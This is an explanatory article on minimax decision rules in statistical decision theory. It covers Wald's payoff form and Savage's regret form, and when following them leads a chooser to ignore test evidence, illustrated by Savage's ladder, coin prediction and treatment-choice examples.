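# Minimax decision rules and the role of evidence in choosing under uncertainty

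## What are minimax rules, and what does it mean for a choice to use evidence?

A minimax rule is a rule for choosing the option whose worst case is least bad when the chooser does not know some fact that affects the outcomes. Statisticians developed the theory in the 1930s and 1940s for people who must act on incomplete data and have no probabilities they trust for the missing facts. Economists later applied it to problems such as choosing a treatment based on trial results.

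A complaint almost as old as the theory is that a person who follows one of these rules may make the same choice whatever the result of a test. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, gave the standard example of a person who throws away a possibly defective ladder however strongly the tests suggest that it is sound. Savage thought that a second minimax rule, which he devised, avoided this problem, but later writers have disputed that. Judging the dispute requires exact definitions of both rules and of "using evidence".

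### States, options and payoffs

Suppose a buyer must either accept or return a batch of goods without knowing whether it is sound or defective. Wald (1950) introduced the subject with a case of this kind in *Statistical Decision Functions*, the founding book of the theory. The batch's two possible conditions are the *states*, the ways the world might be that affect how an option turns out. The *payoff* u(a, s) is the value of the outcome of option a in state s. It is measured in utility, a numerical scale on which a person facing known odds wants the highest possible average. The payoffs here are invented for illustration.

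| Payoff | Batch is sound | Batch is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 6 | −4 |
| Return | −2 | 0 |

The buyer gains 6 by accepting a sound batch and loses 4 in spoiled work by accepting a defective one. The buyer loses 2 in fees and delay by returning a sound batch, and neither gains nor loses anything by returning a defective one.

An option is dominated if the other is at least as good in both states and better in one of them. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the advice to avoid dominated options close to universally accepted. That advice doesn't settle the choice here because each option is better in one state, and Manski sees no clearly best way to choose in that situation. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for it, three of which matter here.

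### Three rules for the same table

The *payoff form* of the minimax rule, also called maximin, looks at the lowest payoff each option can yield and picks the option for which this is highest:

max over a of min over s of u(a, s)

Accepting can yield as little as −4 and returning as little as −2, so a buyer who follows the payoff form returns the batch.

The second rule needs the notion of *regret*, which is the best payoff available in a state minus the payoff of the option chosen:

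r(a, s) = max over a′ of u(a′, s) − u(a, s)

If the batch is sound, the best available payoff is 6, so a buyer who returns it falls short by 8. If it is defective, the best available payoff is 0, so a buyer who accepts it falls short by 4.

| Regret | Batch is sound | Batch is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 4 |
| Return | 8 | 0 |

The *regret form* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, that is, min over a of max over s of r(a, s). The largest regret is 4 for accepting and 8 for returning, so this time the buyer accepts.

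The two forms disagree because the 6 that the buyer could have earned on a sound batch counts in full under the regret form but plays no part under the payoff form, since it is not the worst payoff of either choice. The regret form, however, leaves out any gain or loss that the buyer's choice does not affect. Suppose an insurer pays the buyer 10 whenever a batch is defective, whether or not the buyer accepts it. The payoffs in the second column rise to 6 and 10, the lowest payoffs become 6 for accepting and −2 for returning, and the payoff form switches to accepting. The regrets do not change. Savage gives a similar case, in which a tax in some states and a bonus in others drop out of the calculation because the decision does not affect them.

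The *Bayesian rule* is the usual standard of comparison. The chooser gives each state a probability, revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and takes the option with the highest expected payoff. If p is the probability that the batch is sound, accepting has an expected payoff of 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, and returning has −2p. The buyer accepts whenever p is above one third. This rule uses the whole table, but it needs a value for p. Wald thought a minimax solution reasonable where such a probability does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. (There are also intermediate rules, which replace the single probability with a set of them.)

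### Letting chance decide

So far the buyer has had two options. Wald pointed out that there are always more, because a person can choose between them at random. Savage gives the example of a reader in a rental library who cannot decide between two detective stories and flips a coin. A *randomised option* assigns a probability to each original option, and its payoff in a state is the expected payoff in that state.

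Savage's simplest example of what randomising does is an even-money bet on some event. Betting pays 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, while declining pays 0 either way. The regret of betting is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, and the regret of declining is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Without randomising, the largest regret is therefore 1 for either option. If the person bets with probability q, the expected regret is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. The larger of these is smallest when q is ½, so under the regret form the person flips a fair coin, and the largest expected regret falls to ½. Under the payoff form, the lowest expected payoff is −q, which is highest when q is 0, so the person declines. A Bayesian bets if the event is more likely than not.

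Savage admitted that the coin flip can look odd. One of his examples is a five-dollar bet, at even money, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The regret form of the rule has the person toss a coin to decide whether to take this bet, though almost anyone in 1954 would have gladly bet the other way. Savage concluded that nobody could defend the rule categorically. But someone who follows it can tell a better-informed adviser that no other choice guarantees so low a maximum regret. Savage found this persuasive when that maximum is low compared with what the person might lose by making the adviser's preferred choice.

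Randomising never helps a Bayesian, since an average of two expected payoffs cannot exceed the larger of them. It helps under a minimax rule when the options have their worst cases in different states, because a mixture then spreads the damage. Savage works out the general solution for two options, each of which is best in one of two states: choose the first option with probability

R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)

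where R₁ is the regret of wrongly choosing the first option and R₂ the regret of wrongly choosing the second. For the batch this gives 8/12. The buyer accepts with probability two thirds and has an expected regret of 8/3, about 2.67, in either state, where plain acceptance risked 4. The payoff form also leads to a mixture here, though a more timid one. Accepting with probability one sixth gives an expected payoff of −2/3 in both states, against a worst case of −2 for always returning.

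### Tests and strategies

The buyer now has a test that each batch either passes or fails. The test's *true-pass rate* is the probability that a sound batch passes, say 0.9, and its *false-pass rate* is the probability that a defective batch passes, say 0.2.

Applying the minimax rule to the same payoff table after such a test gives the same choice, whatever the result. A pass makes soundness more likely, but the buyer has no probabilities for it to raise. A defective batch can still pass, and both states remain possible after either result. Wald instead applied the rule before the test, to whole strategies. A *strategy*, which Wald called a "decision function", is a plan, fixed before the test, that specifies what to do after each possible result. Each strategy has an expected payoff in each state, which the buyer can calculate from the payoffs and pass rates without assigning probabilities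 to the states.

A buyer who accepts batches that pass and returns the rest will accept a sound batch nine times in ten. The expected payoff in the sound state is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2. In the defective state it is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8. A strategy's regret is how far its expected payoff falls below the payoff of someone who knew the state, which is 6 for a sound batch and 0 for a defective one.

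| Strategy | Expected payoff if sound | Expected payoff if defective | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 6 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Always return | −2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Accept only if it passes | 5.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accept only if it fails | −1.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 7.2 |

The first two rows are *no-data rules*, strategies under which the buyer makes the same choice whatever the test shows. Manski calls them "data-invariant" in the lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Choosing by a coin flip whose odds do not depend on the test result is also a no-data rule, and the flip gives the buyer no information.

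Strategies can also use chance in a way that depends on the test result, and if the buyer may do this, the two minimax forms again lead to different choices. Under the regret form, the best strategy is the third row as it stands, with an expected regret of 0.8 in both states. Under the payoff form, the buyer does better to accept only a quarter of the batches that pass and return everything else, which brings the expected payoff to −0.2 in both states. Both strategies use the test, so the payoff form does not always lead people to ignore evidence, and whether it does depends on the payoffs.

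### What a test is worth

The *value of a test* is how much it improves the quantity that a rule maximises or minimises. For a buyer using the payoff form, the test raises the best guaranteed payoff from −2/3 to −0.2, a gain of about 0.47. For a buyer using the regret form, it lowers the smallest maximum regret the buyer can guarantee from 2.67 to 0.8, a gain of about 1.87, which is four times as much. A Bayesian who gives the batch a 50% chance of being sound would accept it untested, for an expected payoff of 1. The test raises this to 2.2, so it is worth 1.2.

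These figures are also the most that each buyer would pay. A fee lowers the payoff by the same amount in every state. It also raises regret by that amount, because regret is measured against someone who already knows the state and so would not buy the test. Wald treated costs in much the same way, defining "risk" as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of experimenting. For Savage, cheap tests were the main reason to take minimax rules seriously. The price of an observation usually does not depend on the stakes, so in a large decision a fairly cheap one can reduce the worst regret to a level a person can accept.

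For any rule and any test, we can ask whether the result changes the choice and whether the test has positive value, meaning the chooser would pay for it. The answers can differ, but if the test has positive value, every best strategy must respond to the result, because any no-data rule was already available without the test.

The reverse does not follow. Suppose the buyer's table has a third state, in which the warehouse burns down tonight and the payoff is −5 whatever the buyer does. The lowest payoff of every strategy is now −5. No test of the goods can improve on that, so under the payoff form the buyer would pay nothing for one. But if the test were free, the payoff form would allow the buyer either to follow it or to ignore it, since both have the same lowest payoff. Under the regret form, the third state makes no difference because every option has the same payoff in a fire, so the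 test is still worth 1.87.

For a Bayesian, the two answers agree except when there is an exact tie. A buyer who is 99% sure that the batch is sound would still be about 93% sure after a failed test. That is well above the one-third threshold, so the buyer would accept the batch either way and pay nothing to test it. Minimax rules produce ties much more easily, because a single bad state can determine every strategy's score.

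### Wald, Savage and the two meanings of "loss"

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, outlined the theory in a 1939 paper. By 1945 he had recognised its connection with John von Neumann's theory of games between two players whose interests are directly opposed. In a decision problem, the experimenter plays against Nature, which "chooses" the state. Because the experimenter cannot know Nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to do harm, though he did not suppose that it does.

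Leonard Savage introduced the regret form in a 1951 article on Wald's book, but he took less credit for it than others gave him. He had assumed it was Wald's own idea until Wald told him in conversation that it was Savage's invention. Wald was tentatively sympathetic to it. Strictly speaking, Wald always stated the rule as making the largest negative payoff as small as possible, which is the payoff form with the signs reversed. But he measured the result of a decision by a "loss" that is never below zero and is zero when the decision is correct. If every state has a correct decision, the best payoff in every state is zero, so regret equals negative payoff and the two forms of the rule coincide.

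Savage called the new quantity "loss" rather than "regret", which he found too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that the chooser always finds out afterwards how large the mistake was. Wald had already used "loss" for negative payoff, and the term has had both meanings in the literature ever since. In the batch example, a buyer who returns sound goods has a loss of 2 in Wald's sense and 8 in Savage's. One who accepts sound goods has a loss of −6 in Wald's sense and 0 in Savage's. "Minimise the maximum loss" therefore means returning the batch in Wald's sense and accepting it in Savage's. Savage blamed this confusion for some of the standing objections to minimax rules, including the charge that they are ultrapessimistic, which he thought fair to the payoff form but mistaken about the regret form. He later lost confidence in the regret form. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he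 listed minimax rules, without distinguishing the two forms, among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

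## Why can guarding against the worst payoff make every test irrelevant?

Savage used the following example to argue that the payoff form is "utterly untenable for statistics". A person about to climb their ladder realizes that it may be dangerously defective. They can replace it, which has a utility of −1 whether or not the old ladder was sound, or they can use it. Using it has a utility of 1 if the ladder is sound, because they finish the job, and −10 if it is defective, because they are injured.

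| Payoff | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | −1 | −1 |
| Use | −10 | 1 |

An owner who follows the payoff form and has no test replaces the ladder, because −1 is better than −10. Savage granted that this may not seem objectionable in itself, but he objected to the payoff form when the owner can test the ladder for free.

### Why a pass changes nothing

Let q be the probability that a given strategy leads the owner to use the ladder if it is defective. The expected payoff in that state is

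−10q − (1 − q) = −1 − 9q

An owner who always replaces the ladder gets −1 in both states. Any strategy with q above zero has a lowest payoff below −1, however well it does when the ladder is sound. To keep q at zero, the owner must never use the ladder after a result that a defective ladder could have produced. If defective ladders sometimes pass, the owner can't use the ladder after a pass or a failure.

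Suppose the test has a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 5%.

| Strategy | Expected payoff if defective | Expected payoff if sound | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always use | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Use only if it passes | −1.45 | 0.90 | −1.45 |
| Use only if it fails | −9.55 | −0.90 | −9.55 |

Using the ladder after a pass, rather than always replacing it, lowers the owner's expected payoff by 0.45 if the ladder is defective and raises it by 1.90 if it is sound. Only the 0.45 affects the choice under the payoff form, so the owner replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. Randomising doesn't help, because an owner who uses the ladder after only one pass in ten still has an expected payoff of −1.045 if it is defective, compared with −1 from always replacing it.

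A better test does not help either. If the owner runs the test three times, with independent errors, and uses the ladder only after three passes, the expected payoff is about −1.001 if the ladder is faulty and 0.71 if it is sound. Even with a false-pass rate of one in a million, the lowest expected payoff is −1.000009, which is still below the −1 from not using the ladder.

The owner would still discard the ladder after every pass if a fall cost 1.01 instead of 10, because 1.01 is more than the price of a new ladder. A reasonable fear of falling therefore doesn't explain the choice. The owner would also do the same if the job were worth 1,000 instead of 1.

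A Bayesian with no test would use the ladder if the chance that it was sound were above 9/11, or about 82%. After a pass on the 95% test, any prior chance above about 19% is enough, and after three passes, any above about 0.07%. Someone who would discard the ladder however many tests it passes acts like a Bayesian who was certain from the start that it was defective.

Applying the rule to whole strategies, as Wald did, helped the buyer of the batch but does not help the owner of the ladder. The buyer's safe choice, returning the goods, had its worst payoff when they were sound, so accepting some of the batches that passed raised the lowest payoff. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is sound. The owner can do better than that only if the ladder is sound, so no strategy can raise the lowest payoff above −1.

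### A test that never passes a defective ladder

Savage slightly overstated the point when he wrote that no observation, "however relevant", would influence the owner. Suppose the owner tests the ladder with a weight that no defective ladder can hold, so the false-pass rate is zero, but that one sound ladder in twenty also fails to hold. Using the ladder if it passes and replacing it if it fails gives an expected payoff of −1 if the ladder is defective and 0.90 if it is sound. The lowest payoff is −1, the same as for always replacing the ladder, so the payoff form permits either strategy.

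Savage's statement of the minimax theory breaks such ties with a second principle, the *principle of admissibility*, which rules out dominated options. Savage, following Wald, thought it inexcusable not to rule them out. Using the ladder only if it passes the test is as good as always replacing it if the ladder is defective, and better if it is sound. Always replacing it is therefore dominated, so the owner follows the test. Under this principle, even a test that passed only one sound ladder in a hundred would be worth following, provided it never passed a defective one.

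The principle has no such effect when the test is fallible. If the ladder is defective, always replacing it is then strictly better than any strategy that sometimes uses it, so no strategy dominates always replacing.

The owner would still pay nothing for the weight test. If the ladder is defective, a fee of c lowers the payoff to −1 − c, while an owner who skips the test and buys a new ladder is sure of −1. This holds for any positive fee, even if the test is never wrong, because learning that the ladder is defective does not help an owner who was going to replace it anyway. By contrast, a Bayesian who thinks the ladder equally likely to be sound or defective would pay up to 0.725 for the 95% test and up to 1 for one that is never wrong.

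So the payoff form can lead an owner to use a free test if a pass is always correct. Few real tests are that reliable, and most cost something.

### Predicting the next toss of a coin

Savage's second example, from *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950), allows any amount of evidence and involves no injury. A person watches n independent tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown, then predicts the next toss by naming a number g between 0 and 1. They pay a fine of (1 − g)² if it lands heads or g² if it lands tails, so a guess near 1 brings a small fine for heads and a large one for tails.

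The expected payoff is −p(1 − g)² − (1 − p)g², which simplifies to

−(g − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for guessing a number other than p. The second is the loss that even someone who knew p would expect, because the toss is uncertain. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals ¼.

A person who guesses ½ gets a payoff of −¼ whichever way the coin lands, so the expected payoff is −¼ for every p. If the coin is fair, any other guess g has a lower expected payoff, −¼ − (g − ½)². A fair coin can produce any sequence of tosses, including a thousand heads in a row, so a strategy of guessing something other than ½ after even one sequence has an expected payoff below −¼ if the coin is fair. Under the payoff form, the person must therefore guess ½ whatever the tosses show, and the fair coin has the same role as the defective ladder.

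Suppose 90% of a long run of tosses have been heads. If p is 0.9, the expected fine is 0.09 for guessing 0.9 and 0.25 for guessing ½. The person still guesses ½. Savage thought almost everyone would agree this is foolish.

The regret form gives a different answer. Someone who knew p would guess p and pay an expected fine of p(1 − p), so the regret is the remaining term, (g − p)². The unavoidable cost drops out, and a fair coin is no longer automatically the worst case. If h of the n tosses were heads, the guess with the smallest maximum expected regret is

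g = (h + ½√n) / (n + √n)

Mount (2014) derives this result in *Solving a coin-flip l2 mimimax estimation problem* and describes the guess as the proportion of heads after adding √n imaginary tosses, half of them heads, to the n real ones. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the person adds five heads and five tails and guesses 95/110, or about 0.86.

To see where √n comes from, suppose the person adds a imaginary heads and a imaginary tails. The expected regret is

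[np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2a)²

The first term in the numerator comes from luck in the tosses and is largest for a fair coin. The second comes from the pull towards ½ and is largest for a coin that always lands the same way. When a is ½√n, the two offset each other exactly, the numerator is n/4 for every p, and the expected regret is

1 / (4(1 + √n)²)

No other strategy has a maximum this low. A Bayesian with a particular prior, symmetric around ½, would make the same guesses, as Mount notes. Any other strategy has a higher average regret under that prior and so a higher regret for at least one value of p. (It is an odd prior for a person to hold, since it depends on how many tosses they are going to see.)

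| Tosses seen, 90% of them heads | Guess under payoff form | Guess under regret form | Largest regret of always guessing ½ | Largest expected regret under regret form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.00002 |

With 100 tosses, the strategy in the third column has an expected payoff of about −0.252 if the coin is fair, compared with −0.25 for always guessing ½. That difference of 0.002 is enough to rule out the strategy under the payoff form, even though its expected payoff is about −0.002 if the coin always lands heads, compared with −0.25 for always guessing ½.

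The regret form's guess also has a weakness, which Savage discussed using an example published by Hodges and Lehmann that he attributed to Herman Rubin. The obvious estimate of p is the proportion of heads, h/n, whose expected regret is p(1 − p)/n. With 100 tosses, this is at most 0.0025, slightly above the minimax figure of about 0.0021, but it is below that figure whenever p is less than about 0.29 or more than about 0.71. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax guess is better only if p is within about 0.04 of ½, and then by less than 1%. Savage calculated that a person who gives less than an 84% probability to p being between 0.4 and 0.6 would expect to do better with the plain proportion. He considered this a valid objection to the regret form too, and a sign that it is at best a rule of thumb. This fault is much milder than ignoring the tosses, though, since both estimates get close to p as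 the tosses accumulate.

### The charge of ultrapessimism

Savage first made this complaint in his 1951 article on Wald's book. In a passage Manski quotes, he called the payoff form "ultrapessimistic" and said it could lead to the absurd conclusion that "no amount of relevant experimentation" should stop a person from acting as if completely ignorant. He gave no worked example there, and the ladder example appeared three years later.

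The word combines two complaints that Savage listed separately in the book. The first is that the rule is too pessimistic, to which a defender can reply that people are entitled to be cautious, especially when they have no probabilities to go on. The second is that the rule can lead people to ignore even extensive evidence, which pessimism alone doesn't explain. A Bayesian who thinks the ladder is 80% likely to be defective is pessimistic about it, but would still use it after it passed the 95% test.

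Later writers have mostly focused on the complaint about evidence. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, treats it as the main point of Savage's objection. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, accepts that the complaint matters but disputes Savage's claim that it doesn't apply to minimax regret.

Economists have found the same behaviour in more practical problems than the ladder. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) considers a policy maker who must decide whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. The policy maker has estimates of its effects there, but the effect at home may differ. Keeping the status quo has a certain payoff of zero, and the new policy might do harm. Under the payoff form, the policy maker never adopts the new policy, whatever the estimates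 show, because keeping the status quo has the same role as buying a new ladder. Manski makes the same point about randomised trials of medical treatments, where the payoff form leads a planner to disregard the trial data. Under the regret form, in common settings with balanced trials, the planner comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

One possible repair is to score strategies differently within each state. Wald used the expected payoff, so even a very rare false pass lowers the score. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) considers using a quantile of the payoff instead, such as the median, and finds that the best strategy can then depend on the data if its error probabilities are not too large. For the owner who uses the ladder after a pass on the 95% test, the median payoff is −1 if the ladder is defective, because the test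 catches 19 defective ladders in 20. If the ladder is sound, the median is 1. The lowest median is therefore the same as for always replacing the ladder, and the admissibility principle, applied to medians, again favours following the test. But the median would be the same if the loss from a fall were 10,000 instead of 10, so an owner who used it would ignore how bad a fall is.

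## When exactly does the payoff form ignore evidence?

The owner of the ladder would pay nothing for any test, while the buyer of the batch would pay 0.47 for one that is sometimes wrong. Both follow the payoff form, so the difference must come from their payoffs. We can find it by asking how much the best possible test could help each of them.

### The most that a test can achieve

Suppose a free test always reveals the true state. The chooser can then take the best option in every state, and their lowest payoff is

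C = min over s of max over a of u(a, s)

Call C the *ceiling*. No strategy can guarantee more than this, because in the state where the best payoff is C, every option pays C or less, and a test does not change what the options pay. Without a test, the most the chooser can guarantee is

G = max over a of min over s of u(a, s)

where a includes randomised options. The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the minimum, and G is never above C. If G equals C, no test has any value, however accurate it is. If G is below C, a perfect test is worth C − G.

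| Problem | Ceiling (C) | Best guarantee without a test (G) | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Predicting a coin toss | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Batch of goods | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| Batch of goods, with a possible fire | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The best payoff for the ladder's owner is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound, so the ceiling is −1. The owner can guarantee that without testing, by replacing the ladder. The buyer's best payoffs are 6 and 0, so the ceiling is 0, which the buyer cannot guarantee without testing.

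G equals C exactly when some option, possibly a randomised one, has its lowest payoff in a state where no other option would do better. Replacing the ladder is such an option, but returning the batch is not, because its lowest payoff comes when the goods are sound, and another option would do better in that state.

In Wald's game against Nature, Nature could announce that the ladder is defective and lose nothing, because the owner can then get no more than −1 even if they know it. With the batch, Nature does the most harm by making the goods sound with probability one third, which gives accepting and returning the same expected payoff of −2/3. A buyer who knew the state would get 6 if the goods were sound and 0 if they were defective. The harm therefore depends on the buyer not knowing the state, and a test reduces that ignorance.

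When there are two options and two states, and each option is best in one of the states, no test has value if the best payoff in one state is no higher than the worst payoff in the other. Otherwise, even a poor test has some value if its pass rate differs between the states, because the two options are tied at Nature's best mixture and any evidence is enough to favour one of them. With more states, a test can be informative about the wrong states and so have no value, even though a perfect test would have some.

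Sadler noted that in some problems no experiment has any value under the payoff form. These are the problems in which G equals C.

### Keeping the status quo whatever the data show

The policy maker who never adopts a new policy, whatever the estimates from other countries, is one example of a more general result. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under the payoff form if the status quo's lowest payoff across all states equals its lowest payoff across the states where it is at least as good as the new policy. This condition holds when the status quo is at its worst in a state where it is still the right choice.

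The proof has two steps. First, in states where the new policy is no improvement, giving it to anyone cannot raise the payoff above that of the status quo, so no strategy can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest payoff among those states. Second, always keeping the status quo guarantees its lowest payoff across all states. The condition makes these two amounts equal, so no strategy can guarantee more than this. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume normally distributed estimates, but neither step depends on that, so the result holds for any kind of data.

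Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004) had already proved a special case, in which a planner compares a new treatment with an existing one whose average result is known. The existing treatment has the same payoff in every state, including those where the new one is worse, so the condition holds automatically.

In later lecture slides, Manski works through a version with patients who either recover or don't. The existing treatment cures a known share α of patients, and the new one cures an unknown share β. The planner gives the new treatment to N patients, sees that n of them recover, and then gives it to a share δ(n) of everyone else. The expected recovery rate is

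α + (β − α) × E[δ(n)]

As with a fallible test of the ladder, even a poor treatment can have a lucky trial, so the planner can guarantee α only by never adopting the new one. (There is an exception if the only bad value of β the planner considers possible is zero, since a single recovery would then rule it out.)

Under the payoff form, a tiny expected loss can be enough to rule out using the evidence. Suppose the existing treatment cures half of patients and the planner adopts a new one only if all ten trial patients recover. The worst case for this rule is a new treatment that cures about 45% of patients. That treatment would pass about one trial in 2,700, lowering the expected number of recoveries by 1.7 per 100,000 patients. If the new treatment cures 90%, the same rule raises the expected recovery rate from 50% to about 64%. A planner who follows the payoff form still rejects the rule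 because of the possible loss of 1.7 recoveries per 100,000 patients.

A different problem arises when the payoffs of both options are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that every strategy is then typically optimal under the payoff form, because no strategy guarantees anything, so the planner may use the data or ignore them. In the previous section, the principle of admissibility broke such a tie in favour of using a test, but it cannot do so in their setting. They prove that no strategy dominates any other when, for some range of true average results, even unlimited data would not show whether the new policy helps or harms. Even a strategy that adopts the policy when the estimates are bad and rejects it when they are good is then admissible. Within that range, a strategy that adopts the policy more often than another does worse if the policy is harmful,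 and one that adopts it less often does worse if it is beneficial. To dominate another strategy, a strategy would therefore have to adopt the policy exactly as often as the other at every average in the range, and with normally distributed estimates only an identical strategy does that.

### A ladder needed for a rescue

A small change to Savage's example makes the test valuable. A neighbour is stuck on a roof, and the owner has the only ladder nearby. The owner still loses 1 by discarding a defective ladder, since it could not have helped anyone. If they discard a sound ladder, they lose 5 more because they are blamed for leaving the neighbour there. The payoffs for using the ladder are the same as before.

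| Payoff | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | −1 | −6 |
| Use | −10 | 1 |

The extra 5 has to be a harm the owner actually suffers. If it were only a reward the owner failed to earn, the regret of discarding a sound ladder would increase, but the payoff would still be −1, so the payoff form would give the same answer as before.

The ceiling is still −1, but neither option guarantees it. An owner who uses the ladder with probability q has an expected payoff of −1 − 9q if it is defective and −6 + 7q if it is sound. Both equal about −3.81 when q is 5/16. Without a test, no other choice has a higher minimum expected payoff. A perfect test would raise that minimum by about 2.81.

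Now suppose the owner has the test with a 95% true-pass rate and a 5% false-pass rate. If they use the ladder with probability p after a pass, and never after a failure, the expected payoff is −1 − 0.45p if the ladder is defective and −6 + 6.65p if it is sound. The two payoffs are equal when p is about 0.704.

| Strategy | Expected payoff if defective | Expected payoff if sound | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
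| Always discard | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Always use | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Use with probability 0.3125, untested | −3.81 | −3.81 | −3.81 |
| Use only if it passes | −1.45 | 0.65 | −1.45 |
| Use with probability 0.704 if it passes | −1.32 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The test raises the owner's best guarantee from −3.81 to −1.32, so it is worth about 2.50. Even a very poor test, which passes 55% of sound ladders and 45% of defective ones, would be worth about 0.25.

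The owner still uses a good test oddly, discarding the ladder after nearly three in ten passes and leaving the neighbour on the roof. Compared with following the test, this raises the expected payoff by 0.13 if the ladder is defective and lowers it by 1.97 if it is sound. A Bayesian would follow the test if their prior chance that the ladder is sound were between about 6% and 96%.

The owner's response to the test depends on how bad it is to discard a sound ladder.

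| Payoff of discarding a sound ladder | Chance of using it untested | Chance of using it after a pass | Value of the 95% test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| −6 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| −48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 6.84 | 7.29 |

The first row is Savage's original ladder. The test has some value once discarding a sound ladder is worse than discarding a defective one, but when the payoff for discarding a sound ladder is −1.1, the owner still uses only one in 25 of the ladders that pass. At −48, the owner uses all the ladders that pass and no others. Below −48, the owner also uses some that fail.

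The rescue also shows a gap in a broader argument in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*. The argument takes the lowest payoff of the safer option, the one whose lowest payoff is higher, as a benchmark. Because the test is fallible, a person who sometimes chooses the other option on the basis of the test will sometimes choose it in a state where it pays less than the benchmark. The argument concludes that the strategy's lowest expected payoff must also be below the benchmark, so the person does best to ignore the test. In the rescue, discarding the ladder has a lowest payoff of −6 and using it has −10, so the argument implies that any strategy that depends on the test has a lowest expected payoff below −6. But using the ladder only if it passes has a lowest expected payoff of −1.45. The argument leaves out what the person gets the rest of the time. If the ladder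 is defective, the owner usually discards it, which pays −1, not −6. The argument does work if the safer option is at its own worst in a state where the other option is worse still, as in Manski's trial. The paper presents the result as typical rather than universal, but the argument needs this extra assumption.

### A finding that the payoff form makes information valuable

In *Decision Makers Facing Uncertainty*, a European University Institute working paper, Giordani, Schlag and Zwart (2007) seem to contradict Savage. They find that people who follow the payoff form "value information highly", at least as highly as any Bayesian does.

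In their problem, option A pays 1 in the first state and w in the second, while option B pays 0 and z, with z greater than w. For a fee c, the chooser learns the true state with probability γ and otherwise learns nothing. Giordani and colleagues calculate that a person using the payoff form buys the information if the fee is below

γ(z − w) / (1 + z − w)

The threshold is the same under the regret form. A Bayesian would pay this much only if their prior made them indifferent between A and B, and would pay less if they were more confident about the state.

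The result depends on w being below 1 and z being above 0. Giordani and colleagues make these assumptions to rule out cases where every payoff in one state is higher than every payoff in the other. The ceiling in their problem is the smaller of 1 and z, and the best guarantee without information is z / (1 + z − w), which the assumptions keep below the ceiling. If w were 1 or more, choosing A would guarantee 1, and if z were 0 or less, choosing B would guarantee z. In both cases the guarantee would equal the ceiling. The assumptions therefore exclude exactly the cases in which information has no value under the payoff form. On their scale, Savage's ladder has z = 0, just outside the permitted range, while the rescue ladder has w = −4/7 and z = 5/7, which satisfy both assumptions.

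The same working paper also includes a choice between a safe option with a fixed payoff and an uncertain one that could turn out better or worse. This choice has the structure of Savage's ladder, and a person using the payoff form always takes the safe option. Giordani and colleagues don't offer the chooser any information in this problem, but if they did, the chooser would pay nothing for it.

Their argument for the threshold shows only that never buying is a mistake when the fee is below it, not that the chooser should always buy. For a perfect test of the rescue ladder, the threshold is about 3.94, more than the 2.81 the test adds to the owner's guarantee. At any positive fee below the threshold, the owner does best to buy the test with probability 5/7 and otherwise discard the ladder untested. With a fee of 1, this guarantees about −1.71, compared with −2 from always buying.

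Giordani and colleagues then used their theory to classify people in fifteen European countries by their answers to a 1999 survey. They took wanting a job without too much pressure as a sign that a person values information, and therefore as evidence that the person is not a Bayesian. They estimated that about 39% of people were Bayesians, 23% followed the payoff form, 6% followed the regret form, and the rest fit none of the three. This part of the classification is weak because how much a person values information under the payoff form depends on the payoffs they face, which the survey did not cover.

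### How one more state can make the test worthless again

A person using the payoff form won't necessarily pay attention to tests just because the cautious option can turn out badly, as it can in the rescue. Suppose the owner realises that the gutter supporting the ladder might break. If it did, they would fall even from a sound ladder. But if they discarded the ladder, people would still blame them, since nobody else knows about the gutter.

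| Payoff | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound | Ladder is sound but gutter breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Use | −10 | 1 | −10 |

The best payoff in the third state is −6, so the ceiling falls from −1 to −6. Always discarding the ladder guarantees −6, so the owner would now pay nothing for any test of the ladder or the gutter. The owner would also discard the ladder after every pass on the 95% test, because using it after just one pass in a thousand would lower the expected payoff in the third state to about −6.004.

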